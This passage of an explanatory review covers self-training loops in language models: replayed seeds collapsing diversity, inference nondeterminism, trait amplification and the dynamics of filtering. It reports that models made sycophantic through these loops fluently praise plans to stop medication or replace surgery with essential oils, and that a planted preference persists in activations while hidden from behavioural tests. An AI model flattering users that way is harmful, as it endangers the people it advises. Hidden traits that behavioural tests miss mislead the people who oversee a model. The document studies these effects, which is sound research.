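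The damage from a replayed seed also spreads to texts sampled with other seeds. Liu and Han used the replayed seed for 30% of the prompts for StableLM-3B and independent seeds for the rest. After three rounds, diversity was 0.37 among the texts with the replayed seed and still 0.98 among the others. After five rounds, it had fallen to 0.20 and 0.83. Once a phrase is common in the training text, the model begins to write it even without the random draws that made it common.

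### One phrase, from the draws into the weights

In the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B run, the dominant phrase was "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions". None of the prompts contain it, and the untrained model never produced it with independent seeds. With seed 42, the untrained model produced it in 2 of 800 texts, about 75 words in. The phrase appeared in 16 texts after one round of training, 577 after two, and all 800 after three, still at about the same place.

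The phrase that comes to dominate the texts depends on the seed. When Liu and Han repeated the run with seed 43, diversity collapsed just as badly, but the dominant phrase was "powerful automotive German military". The two runs would look similar if compared only by their diversity scores, 0.15 and 0.07, although their texts have little in common. Models that number their tokens the same way can develop the same phrases under the same seed. "Car wash" came to appear in 67% of the texts from one Qwen model and 93% of those from another, but it appeared in neither model's run with independent seeds.

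To find out how much of the repetition was in the weights, Liu and Han retrained the final model of each run and generated text under both seed rules:

| Weights from the run with | Seed used to generate text | Unique four-word sequences | Texts that contain the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed seed | Shared seed 42 | 0.153 | 100% |
| Replayed seed | One seed per prompt | 0.822 | 46% |
| Independent seeds | One seed per prompt | 0.998 | 0% |
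| Independent seeds | Shared seed 42 | 0.969 | 0% |

Changing the seed rule restored most of the diversity, but nearly half of the texts still contained the phrase. The model had learned it, and the shared draws had made it appear in every text. Correcting the seed at this point would leave a damaged model, although a restarting loop could go back to the base model and generate new text. The last row shows that using the shared seed once is fairly harmless. The healthy model lost 0.03, and Liu and Han found a loss of nearly the same size in the untrained model.

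### A tipping point in one probability

Liu and Han describe the feedback with a model of a single token at a single position. If its probability is p in one round, then in the next it is

p′ = p + η·(w(p) − p),

where η, between 0 and 1, is the part of the gap between p and w(p) that a round of training closes. With independent draws for each prompt, the average of w(p) is p, so the token has no tendency to rise or fall. A replayed shared draw keeps x fixed. The token then gains whenever

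x < p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p).

For any x below 1, this creates a tipping point. If x is 0.1, the token gains probability when it is above about 2.7% and loses it when below. With η = 0.5, a token that starts at 3.0% reaches 48% after five rounds, while one that starts at 2.5% falls to 0.3%. Close to the tipping point, each round multiplies a small gap by 1 + η·(x/p − 1), or about 2.4, so the growth exponent is 0.86. In this model, a replayed seed can therefore also amplify a difference introduced only once. Nobody has tested this prediction by giving two runs the same replayed seed and slightly different starting text.

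A new shared seed each round removes the steady push but leaves a lot of noise, since all 2,100 texts depend on one set of draws. For a rare token, the variance under the model is about that of a sample of two independent texts, so a phrase can become common by luck. Liu and Han followed three runs of this kind for eight rounds. In StableLM-3B, "British Army Chief General" first appeared in round four, in 3.4% of texts, and grew every round to 14.5%. In Minitron-4B, the most frequent phrase jumped from 7% to 30% of texts in the last round. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the top phrase stayed below 8%.

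The equation explains the order of the four seed rules but not which phrase comes to dominate or which models lose the most diversity. It treats one token at a time, while chance favors hundreds of token-and-position pairs at the start. Across thirteen models that trained on a common pool, those whose first texts overlapped more under the shared seed tended to keep more of their diversity (a rank correlation of 0.65). If η were the same for every model, the models with the most overlap should have collapsed fastest. StableLM-2-1.6B and StableLM-3B started with the same overlap, 9% of texts, but after one round their diversity scores were 0.90 and 0.70. The models must differ in how strongly they respond to fine-tuning, which the equation takes as given.

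### What remains with independent seeds

Independent seeds prevented the fast collapse, but the models still changed. Liu and Han measured the perplexity of the models' texts under an older model, GPT-2-large, where higher perplexity means the text is harder to predict. For five of the eight models, perplexity rose over three rounds to between 1.3 and about 2 times its starting value, and the texts became longer. This slow drift fits the theory that errors accumulate gradually, which assumes fresh samples every round.

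StableLM-2-1.6B drifted about as much in a continuing loop as in a restarting one. After three rounds, the two versions had nearly the same diversity and perplexity, and both measures stayed level for two more rounds. Carrying over the weights therefore added little drift here, unlike in the preference-training loops where Roe and colleagues saw traits grow.

The other three models became incoherent, but their diversity scores were still high. Granite-3.3-2B wrote meaningless strings of words after two rounds. After three, it wrote loops of brackets and punctuation, and 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. Its diversity score was 0.996 because no two texts were garbled in the same way. Two Qwen models deteriorated more slowly, into word lists and sudden changes of language, and also scored 0.98 or higher. The perplexity of their texts rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its starting value.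 Because the diversity score measures repetition, it should be used with at least one measure of coherence.

### A published pipeline, and the limits of the evidence

Liu and Han also checked the code behind Kazdan and colleagues' *Collapse or Thrive*, which compared replacing and accumulating training data. The script sends 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requests 64 texts from each, all with the same seed. The seeds restart from zero in every run, so each round uses the same ones. When Liu and Han ran this call with a small stand-in model and the original version of vLLM, only 64 of the 4,096 texts it returned were distinct.

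The data that Kazdan and colleagues released look similar. In one round's output from the model Gemma-2-27B, 12,531 entries contained only 907 different texts. Three quarters of the entries were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that one call would produce.

The audit shows that the seed pattern occurs in published work, but not how much of the reported behaviour it caused. Liu and Han did not rerun the experiments with independent seeds or check whether other published collapses used a replayed seed. A recount can't separate copies the seed produced from those the model would have written anyway, and the call doesn't explain why some texts occurred only four or 27 times. The comparison of replacement with accumulation rests on bell curves and another statistical method, neither of which involves a language model.

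The study's experiments cover models with 1 to 4 billion weights, Wikipedia prompts and one fine-tuning method. Most conditions were run only once, although the main contrast held with a second seed in three models. The difference between 0.15 and 0.95 is far larger than the variation between reruns, so the collapse is unlikely to be chance. The smaller differences in the table and the growth of particular phrases under changing seeds are much less certain. Nobody appears to have replicated the study yet.

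The fast loss also disappears at a sampling temperature of 0.7. After six rounds at that temperature, runs with replayed and independent seeds differed by less than 0.02 in both StableLM models. Diversity fell slowly in all of them, from 0.99 to about 0.92 in StableLM-2-1.6B. A plausible but untested explanation is that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with a moderate probability, the kind that a lucky draw can put into many texts at once.

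### When identical runs give different text

Sharing a seed makes texts too similar, but rounding can make two runs with the same seed, prompts and weights write different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this to changes in batch size, the number of prompts that the software processes together. A graphics processor gives the same result each time it repeats the same multiplication. But when the batch size changes, the software may divide long sums differently between the processor's cores, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it.

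Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

More recent measurements suggest that batching changes about 1% of top choices in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared running texts alone with running them in batches of 32. In a small Qwen model, batching changed the top choice at 320 of 32,640 positions in bfloat16, at 45 in float16 (which is eight times more precise), and at none in 32-bit arithmetic. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) also found a change on 1.0% of prompts in bfloat16 when the batch size rose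 from 1 to 50.

If each position had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 128-token text generated by greedy decoding would have a 72% chance of changing somewhere. The actual rate depends on the set-up in ways that are hard to predict. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests on another version of the model, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the positions in 384-token texts, but at none in 512-token texts. A developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that batching had no effect.

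Most of these changes barely affect accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the solutions changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answers changed on only 33 and 16. A loop that trains on correct solutions would therefore keep mostly the same problems, but often with differently worded solutions.

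Sampling at temperature 1 is sensitive too, because rounding can change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost equal ratios of probability to random number. When Liu and Han reran the same prompts with the same seed, only 13% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts and 7% of SmolLM2-1.7B's were identical to the originals. Yet complete reruns of the loop ended with almost the same diversity, so the overall outcome can be quite stable even when individual texts are hard to reproduce.

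Rounding is a serious obstacle to measuring how a tiny one-off difference grows in a restarting loop. In the OLMo test, a tiny change to the weights altered about a third of the greedy answers. If rounding alone alters most of the sampled texts, it may hide the effect of the one-off difference by the end of the first round.

### Making a loop repeatable without repeating its draws

Liu and Han fix the shared draws by giving each request its own seed, calculated from the run's main seed, the round and the request's position. For example, request 17 in round 3 of a run with main seed 42 gets the seed 42,300,017. Leaving out the seed also gives each prompt independent draws within a batch. But vLLM's own seed defaults to 0, according to its *Reproducibility* guide, so the random numbers may repeat every time the program restarts. This repetition did no harm in Liu and Han's loop, where each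 prompt had its own draws. It could still mislead someone who runs replicas with the default settings, because the replicas may share random numbers and look more consistent than independent runs would.

A developer can check an existing loop by looking for a single seeded settings object passed to a whole batch, and for a seed that doesn't change between rounds. If the code is unavailable, the developer can check the generated texts instead, because a reused seed makes different prompts produce the same opening words far too often.

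Even with separate seeds, the rounding problem remains unless the software adds numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With the order fixed, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, on two larger models. These modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while Xin and colleagues' own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Another option, from Yuan and colleagues, is to store the weights in 16 bits but do all the arithmetic in 32.

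Developers who want reproducible text can easily bring back the first problem while solving the second. The example code in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide turns on the deterministic mode, then sends three different prompts with one settings object and seed 42. This is fine for a demonstration, but a loop that used the same code every round at temperature 1 would recreate the conditions under which Liu and Han's models collapsed. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). However, Liu and Han point out that SGLang gives several samples from one request the same seed, which a proposed fix would change.

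Even deterministic modes give repeatable results only under certain conditions. In vLLM, repeatability is guaranteed only on the same hardware and with the same vLLM version. In Xin and colleagues' tests of SGLang, seeded texts stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which another request used greedy decoding or a cut-off for improbable tokens. Twin runs therefore need the same seeds, hardware, software version and sampling method.

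## A few starting examples more or less: when a trait grows, persists or fades

A self-training loop can pass on traits, such as a habit of flattering the user, as well as words and phrases. Roe and colleagues appear to have run the most extensive experiments on how traits change over the rounds, scoring more than 1,000 models. They studied seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, and a mystical, gushing tone they call bliss.

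### Planting a trait and scoring it

Each run begins by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples that show the trait. In the chat setting, this model answers everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. A fresh copy of the original model is then trained on these answers and writes the answers for the next round. The document setting works the same way, except that the model writes free-form text from an opening line. The third setting uses preference training with DPO, mostly in continuing loops.

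GPT-4o-mini, another language model, grades the answers to 12 fixed questions from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait. Each grade is an average of the numbers it might give, weighted by their probabilities. If 75 has a probability of 0.4, 80 has 0.3 and 70 has 0.2, the grade is 75.6. A run counts as amplifying if its score in round four or later is at least 15 points above the first model's score. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the grading. But the rule uses the highest score from several rounds, so random variation has several chances to push a score past the threshold.

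### Growth is rare when models only imitate

Superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but faded with 26, in loops that generated only 30 or 40 answers a round. In the document setting, 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia shares, and two for reckless advice. In a model with 32 billion weights, bliss and reckless advice grew with 30 documents a round but held steady or faded with 50.

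Traits stayed level with larger batches. Bliss was roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers a round, and in another experiment it lasted for 20 rounds without growing. Sampling noise may explain part of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a batch of 30 has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a batch of 1,000. Several of the clearest cases of growth used batches of 30 or 40, where chance can greatly change how common a trait is in one round.

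### Sensitive dependence or a lucky run

Roe and colleagues repeated some of the chat runs that had amplified, with the same settings and new random seeds. They either kept the first model or retrained it as well. The table shows how many of the new runs amplified.

| Trait | First model kept | First model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
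| Hopelessness, restarting loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

These runs may not show that the loop magnifies tiny differences, because they stood out in a sweep over many settings, and extreme results often fail to repeat. If about 4% of runs amplified by chance, whatever the settings, a sweep of 270 runs would still produce about a dozen striking cases, and 96% of the attempts to repeat them would fail.

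Superstitious optimism fits this explanation well. The trait grew in none of the 20 new runs, so its true chance of growing at those settings is probably below 14%. It would then also fail to grow in most runs with 24 starting examples, so the difference between 24 and 26 examples may be luck.

Hopelessness is different, because it grew again in two thirds of the restarting runs that kept the first model. Sycophancy also seems to depend on more than luck. Its five successes apparently all came from one of the four configurations that Roe and colleagues repeated. If the successes were spread at random among the 40 runs, all five would fall within the same configuration's ten runs only about once in 650 times. Some first models or settings probably make growth more likely.

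The simpler explanation for the failures after retraining is that the number of starting examples was near a steep threshold. Roe and colleagues chose that number by searching for the smallest set that gave the first model a certain trait score. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough to reach a score of 5, 16 to reach 40, and 18 to pass 80. Near the threshold, a model retrained with another seed often doesn't acquire the trait at all, so the loop has nothing to amplify. The search probably also favoured lucky training runs, because it selected the smallest set that worked. Two extra examples can therefore change the trait score greatly in the first round of fine-tuning, even if later rounds amplify nothing.

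### A twin-run test

To test whether two extra examples change the odds that a trait grows, an experimenter could run replicas with 24 examples and with 26. They would have to choose the settings before seeing any results. Distinguishing a 25% chance of growth from a 5% chance would take roughly 50 runs of each.

Whether the loop magnifies the difference is a separate question, and answering it requires twins. One twin would train on 24 examples and the other on the same 24 plus two more at the end. With the batch size of two that Roe and colleagues used, the extra pair would add one training step per pass through the data. Everything else, including the random draws, would be the same for both.

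If the twins start with nearly the same score but end up as far apart as replicas, the loop magnifies small differences. If they stay close while the replicas scatter, the random draws decide the outcome and the two examples matter little. The experimenter could also save the models from rounds two, three and four and continue each with new seeds. The outcome would be fixed by the earliest round from which most continuations agree.

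### Why continuing preference training amplifies

Continuing DPO gave much more consistent results. With 80 or more answer pairs a round, superstitious optimism grew in every run, at all five values of the penalty β. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, while reckless advice barely increased.

A simple model explains why most of this growth disappears when each round restarts from the original model. Let t be the amount by which the latest model's trait exceeds the original model's. The preferred answers come from the latest model and show the trait at level t, while the rejected ones come from the original model and show it at zero, so suppose that a round of DPO pushes the model by c·t. A restarting loop applies this push to the original model, and a continuing loop adds it to what the latest model already has:

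restarting: t′ = c·t

continuing: t′ = t + c·t = (1 + c)·t

If c is 0.9, the trait shrinks by 10% each round in the restarting loop and nearly doubles each round in the continuing one. The trait grows in a restarting loop only if c is greater than 1, which requires strong training. This fits the one restarting configuration that amplified the trait, which combined a constant learning rate with a large set of pairs. The penalty doesn't prevent the trait from building up in a continuing loop, because it measures departures only from each round's starting model.

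Carrying over the weights isn't enough to make a trait grow. Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained one model continually on its own documents, and hopelessness in the chat setting behaved much the same with and without restarts. When a model only imitates its own answers, it is trained towards its current behaviour, so nothing in the training pushes the trait further. DPO adds such a push by contrasting the answers with those of a model that shows less of the trait. The trait also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of from the original model.

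In the simple model, continuing DPO also multiplies a small gap between twins by 1 + c each round, until both approach the top of the scale and the gap closes. The gap's maximum size is unknown.

### What happens to the text as a trait grows

In the chat and document settings, models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. One model scored close to the maximum for superstitious optimism while writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. Models with growing hopelessness repeated apologies or single words. The judge's trait score can therefore keep rising after the text has stopped being useful, and some of the recorded amplification is a form of model collapse.

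Sycophancy was an exception. Models that became more sycophantic still wrote fluently while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

In continuing DPO, coherence scores usually stayed high, but sentences became very short by round four. As superstitious optimism grew, the models' choice of words at first became less predictable, so they weren't simply settling on one stock answer. It became more predictable again in the three runs that lost most of their coherence. Roe and colleagues think losing coherence naturally limits amplification. They consider continuing DPO the most worrying case because a model can become more biased while still seeming to work.

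### A planted preference over ten rounds

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten restarting rounds. Only the first model trained on text about owls. Each later model trained on number sequences that the previous model wrote, after a filter removed anything that contained words. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share fell to 56% after one round and to 21% after ten.

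The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so it can stand in for a run without the preference. The gap between it and the runs with the preference shrank by about 10% a round between rounds one and ten, a growth exponent of about −0.11. The planted difference was large, and a tiny one might behave differently. The three runs also stayed close together, ending with 11, 12 and 15 mentions in 60 answers, a spread no larger than sampling error would produce. However, Vo and colleagues had chosen two of the three first models because a large share of their output passed the filter.

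Eight first models were trained with the same recipe but different seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, so the trait score did not distinguish them, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One model wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, so its successor had very little to train on, and the preference for owls died out.

A score of zero can also be misleading, because two loops can look identical on a behavioural test and still differ internally. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, a short instruction that precedes the conversation, the models from round ten stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as those of the first models. Adding the shift from one of these models to the original model's activations made the original model mention owls in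 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.

### Why a theory of learning predicts growing biases

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) expect repeated training to strengthen biases. They use iterated learning, a theory in which each learner studies data from the previous one and then produces data for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rules behind the data. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, adopts the most probable rule, and generates new data from it.

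Suppose there are two possible rules. Under rule A, 60% of sentences are long, and under rule B, 40% are. The prior gives A a probability of 70%. If each learner sees only one sentence, it always adopts A, because even a short sentence only lowers the odds for A from 2.3 to about 1.6. If each learner sees 100 sentences, a chain following B switches to A in about 4% of rounds, and a chain following A switches to B in about 1%. In the long run, the chain follows A about 80% of the time, which is more than the prior's 70%.

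The exaggeration comes from always choosing the most probable rule. If learners instead pick a rule at random according to its probability, the chain follows A exactly 70% of the time. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) restates the general result that such chains converge to the learners' prior, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

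A growing bias can make separate runs more alike. If one chain starts with A and another with B, and each learner sees 100 sentences, the difference between their chances of following A shrinks by about 5% a round. With more data per round, it shrinks more slowly. Similarly, Guo and colleagues say that using 50,000 passages a round in their own loop should slow the growth of biases without stopping it. Runs could separate if the prior has several peaks, since Ren and colleagues prove only that a chain settles on one of them, not necessarily the highest.

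Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments pass examples between models in prompts, without changing any weights. In one, models had to work out which objects switch on a light. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to conclude that the screen was off, especially when this hint was strong and the examples gave little evidence against it. The researchers also trained Llama-2-7B with repeated DPO, and its answers became steadily longer. Another model chose the preferred answers, and asking it to favour concise ones slowed the growth, so much of the growth may have come from that model's preferences.

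The theory may agree with Roe and colleagues' results. A restarting loop gives every round the original model's prior. The theory therefore predicts that superstitious optimism, which the original model lacks, should fade, while biases that model already has should persist or grow. Repeating the experiment with both planted traits and the model's own biases would test this explanation.

### Biases the model already has

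In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a bias of this second kind. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 political news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles for the next round. A classifier rated 47% of its output as right-leaning before any fine-tuning and 54% after training on the balanced human articles. The share reached 68% by the sixth round of training on generated text, then levelled off.

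The model's greedy decoding, which favours common phrasings, may have contributed to the growth. The text also became repetitive and, by round ten, mostly incoherent, so a classifier trained on human articles may not have judged it reliably. The 66 models come from only six runs, one per condition, so it is unknown how much repeat runs of the same condition would vary.

Keeping 10% of the human articles in every round brought the right-leaning share down to 42% at round ten. When Wang and colleagues started from centrist articles only, the centrist share still rose from 73% to 88% with the same measure in place. They interpret this as bias growing without model collapse, but all the human articles in that experiment were centrist, so the model was also moving closer to its original data. They also argue that bias and collapse have separate causes, because only 389 neurons were linked to both,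 out of 3,243 linked to bias and 1,033 linked to text quality. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 360 neurons by chance, so the overlap suggests that the two effects are roughly independent but doesn't show that they use separate neurons.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) compared restarting and continuing loops directly. They trained a model with half a billion weights on short professional biographies and reported that its associations between gender and occupation grew stronger in both kinds of loop. Restarting therefore doesn't seem to prevent growth when the bias is already in the starting model. One of their measures is the gap between how well the model recognises men's and women's occupations. In a continuing loop where the model completed the openings of real biographies, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round,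 while the score on a general knowledge test barely changed. After five rounds the gap was 19.4, and the knowledge score had dropped from 42 to 32.

The gap didn't always grow steadily. When the model wrote complete biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in round two, then returned to 13.5 by round five as the model lost accuracy. A gap can therefore shrink because the model becomes worse for everyone.

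A trait may also need to be common enough at the start to grow. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) predicts that features such as dashes and hedging phrases become more frequent in each round because sampling produces them often, while complex sentence structure disappears. Exclamation marks were an exception in GPT-2, apparently because they were initially too rare to start this feedback.

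### Lock-in between a model and its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) adds people to the loop. A model learns from its users' opinions and repeats them back. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, become more confident, and pass their stronger opinions on to the next model.

Their mathematical model has one language model and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user keeps making new measurements. The language model gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's confidence a weight of λ₂. After the model's confidence has travelled to all the users and back, it returns multiplied by

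(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂.

When the product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and the new measurements bring everyone to the true value. When it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows only linearly, so the group becomes certain before it has corrected its early errors. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1. In simulations with a product of 1.1, every run settled on a false value. Because the early errors are random, two runs with the same settings would usually settle on different values. Small differences from the first few rounds would become permanent, even though each run looks increasingly stable.

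Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 users. The simulated users started with varied opinions on four controversial topics and repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised what they all believed. On every topic, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. No weights changed, and the users received no new evidence. In the mathematical model, new evidence pulls beliefs back towards the truth.

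Evidence from real users is mixed. In about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas declined over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward when new model versions arrived. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues consider this early evidence because other changes around the same dates could have had the same effect. They call for randomised experiments.

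## Filters and curation rules

Most self-training loops keep only part of what the model writes. If the rule for keeping text slightly favours one kind, it does so in every round, and an effect too small to notice in one round can become large. Whether a difference introduced only once also grows depends on the rule. The outcome is quite different for a pool that copies itself, a filter with a fixed preference, and a filter that keeps outputs consistent with the model's other outputs.

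### A pool that grows from its own contents

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate 52,445 new tasks from 175 hand-written ones. Each prompt showed the model eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier. A new task joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every task already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the completed pool. The filter removed near-copies better than it removed mistakes. In a sample of 200 tasks, 92% made sense, but only 54% also had a suitable input and a correct answer.

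A Pólya urn shows what would happen if such a pool simply copied itself. The urn holds balls of two colours, which stand for two kinds of task. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. A colour drawn early becomes more common, so it is drawn more often later. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plots five urns that start with one ball of each colour. The shares level off at five different values, and the first few draws largely determine these values. With this starting mix, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

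A larger starting pool limits the spread. The final share follows a Beta distribution, as *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) notes. If the urn starts with T balls, of which a share p have one colour, the variance of the final share is

p·(1 − p)/(T + 1).

With 175 balls split about evenly, the standard deviation is √(0.25/176), or about 4 percentage points. With ten balls it would be 15 points.

Half of this variance arises in the first 175 draws, when the pool is only 0.3% of the way to 52,445 tasks. The colour of the first ball drawn changes the expected final share by 1/176, or 0.57 points, while the colour of the 10,000th changes it by only 0.01 points. The urn preserves early chance differences without magnifying them, so its growth exponent is zero. Adding two starting tasks of one kind, which raises its share from 88 of 175 to 90 of 177, would raise the expected final share by the same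 0.56 points. Detecting that difference would take about 700 runs with each starting set, because the final share has a spread of 4 points across runs.

Self-Instruct should be much more stable than an urn, because six of the eight examples in every prompt come from the fixed human tasks. Suppose each new task is of the same kind as one of its eight examples, chosen at random. The generated tasks then drift back towards the mixture in the human tasks, and an early deviation fades in proportion to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of generated tasks. Less than 1% of a deviation present after 100 tasks would remain at the end. Separate runs would finish with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, compared with 4 for the urn. The effect of the two extra starting tasks would also be much easier to detect, with about five runs per starting set, because those tasks keep appearing in prompts and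 results vary less between runs.

The novelty filter adds to this stability because it is more likely to reject common kinds of task, which tend to resemble something already in the pool. GPT-3 also isn't retrained while the pool grows, so differences can't build up in its weights. *SeRL* (2025) uses the same 0.7 cut-off in a loop that retrains the model as it goes, which allows such differences to build up. It also drops questions on which the model's answers agree too much or too little.

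The copying assumption leaves out the fact that a model writes some kinds of task more easily than others, and that some kinds pass the filter more often. Neither tendency averages out over the rounds.

### A filter with a fixed preference

Suppose a filter keeps text of kind A at 1.05 times the rate of kind B. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, every round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.05. Starting from an even mixture, A makes up 62% of the text after ten rounds and 92% after fifty.

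A difference in the starting mixture doesn't grow in this way. If one run starts with 51% of A and another with 50%, the first run's odds of A are 4% higher at the start and still 4% higher after fifty rounds. The gap between their shares of A shrinks from one percentage point to about 0.3, because both shares are approaching 100%. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the gap between these two runs stays constant, while the gap between a loop with the 5% preference and one without it grows by 0.049 every round.

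People who choose among a model's outputs produce the same dynamics. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, consider a user who picks one of K candidates, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward that the user attaches to an output. The next model trains on the chosen outputs. With very many candidates, one round changes the probability of output x to

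p(x)·e^(r(x)) / (average of e^r).

A 5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.049. Fewer candidates slow the process. For small reward differences, two candidates give half the speed and four give three quarters. The image service Midjourney offers users four images per prompt.

Without real data, the loop converges on the outputs with the highest reward, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that it preserves their original proportions relative to each other. One-off differences between two runs with the same reward therefore fade if they involve low-reward outputs, which both runs eventually stop producing. Differences in the proportions of top-scoring outputs persist. If one run starts with twice as much of one top-scoring output as of another, that ratio never changes.

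In each of ten rounds of one experiment, an image model generated 50,000 small pictures and trained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. A second reward, a classifier's confidence in whichever of ten classes it rated most likely, was not designed to favour any class. The class shares still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three repeat runs gave similar curves. Developers who filter for "quality" could easily introduce a preference in the same way.

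If 10% of each round's data is real and evenly split, the 5% preference raises A's share to about 60%, where it levels off. Each round also removes about 11% of any one-off gap, so differences in the starting share fade. Raising the preference from 5% to 6% moves the final share to about 62%, a lasting gap of two points. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced with two real pictures for every selected one.

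The same paper loosens the stability condition that Bertrand and colleagues proved for unfiltered loops, which required more than two real examples for every generated one. In that theorem's notation, the new condition is λ < c/(2Lε). If the best available model fits the real data closely, ε is small and the loop is stable near that model even when most of the data is generated.

### When users' preferences follow the model

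Later work drops the assumption that all curators have the same, unchanging preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies how a model can move away from what its users want when some of the curation is noisy or malicious. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) covers users who disagree, and finds that mixing in reference data still gives a stable result.

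In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, the loop has one resting state for each distinct output, in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it. An output takes over if it starts with a large enough share and enough support from users, so this loop has tipping points that a loop with fixed preferences lacks. With enough real data, the loop reaches the same mixture of outputs from any starting point.

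In the main test, an image model went through 20 rounds of self-training without real data. Its output ended up more than 95% aeroplanes when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and moved towards cats when they initially preferred cats. With 90% real data, the output stayed close to an even mixture in both cases. The test doesn't show that a small initial advantage grows, because the two starting preferences were completely different. The preferences also moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original preference still had a weight of about 82% after 20 rounds, and a fixed preference would have produced much the same collapse.

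The theorem about real data also limits generated data far more strictly than the experiment suggests is necessary. For users with hardly any preference, generated data can make up at most a sixth of the mixture. At the strength of preference in the experiment, the limit is less than one generated example in ten billion. Wei and colleagues say that their constants describe the worst case. The evidence that 10% generated data is safe comes from the experimental runs, most of which they did only once.

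### Keeping answers that agree

A loop without human curators or answer keys can use the model's agreement with itself as a filter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability p. It answers twice, and the loop keeps the answer only if both attempts match. The share of the first answer in the training data, and so its probability in the next round, is

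p′ = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

This filter squares the odds each round, which doubles the log-odds. A starting value of 0.51 rises to 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.65 and then 0.78 over five rounds, while a starting value of 0.49 falls to 0.22. The tipping point is 0.50, where the growth exponent is ln 2, or 0.69 per round. Unlike a fixed preference, this filter magnifies a one-off difference.

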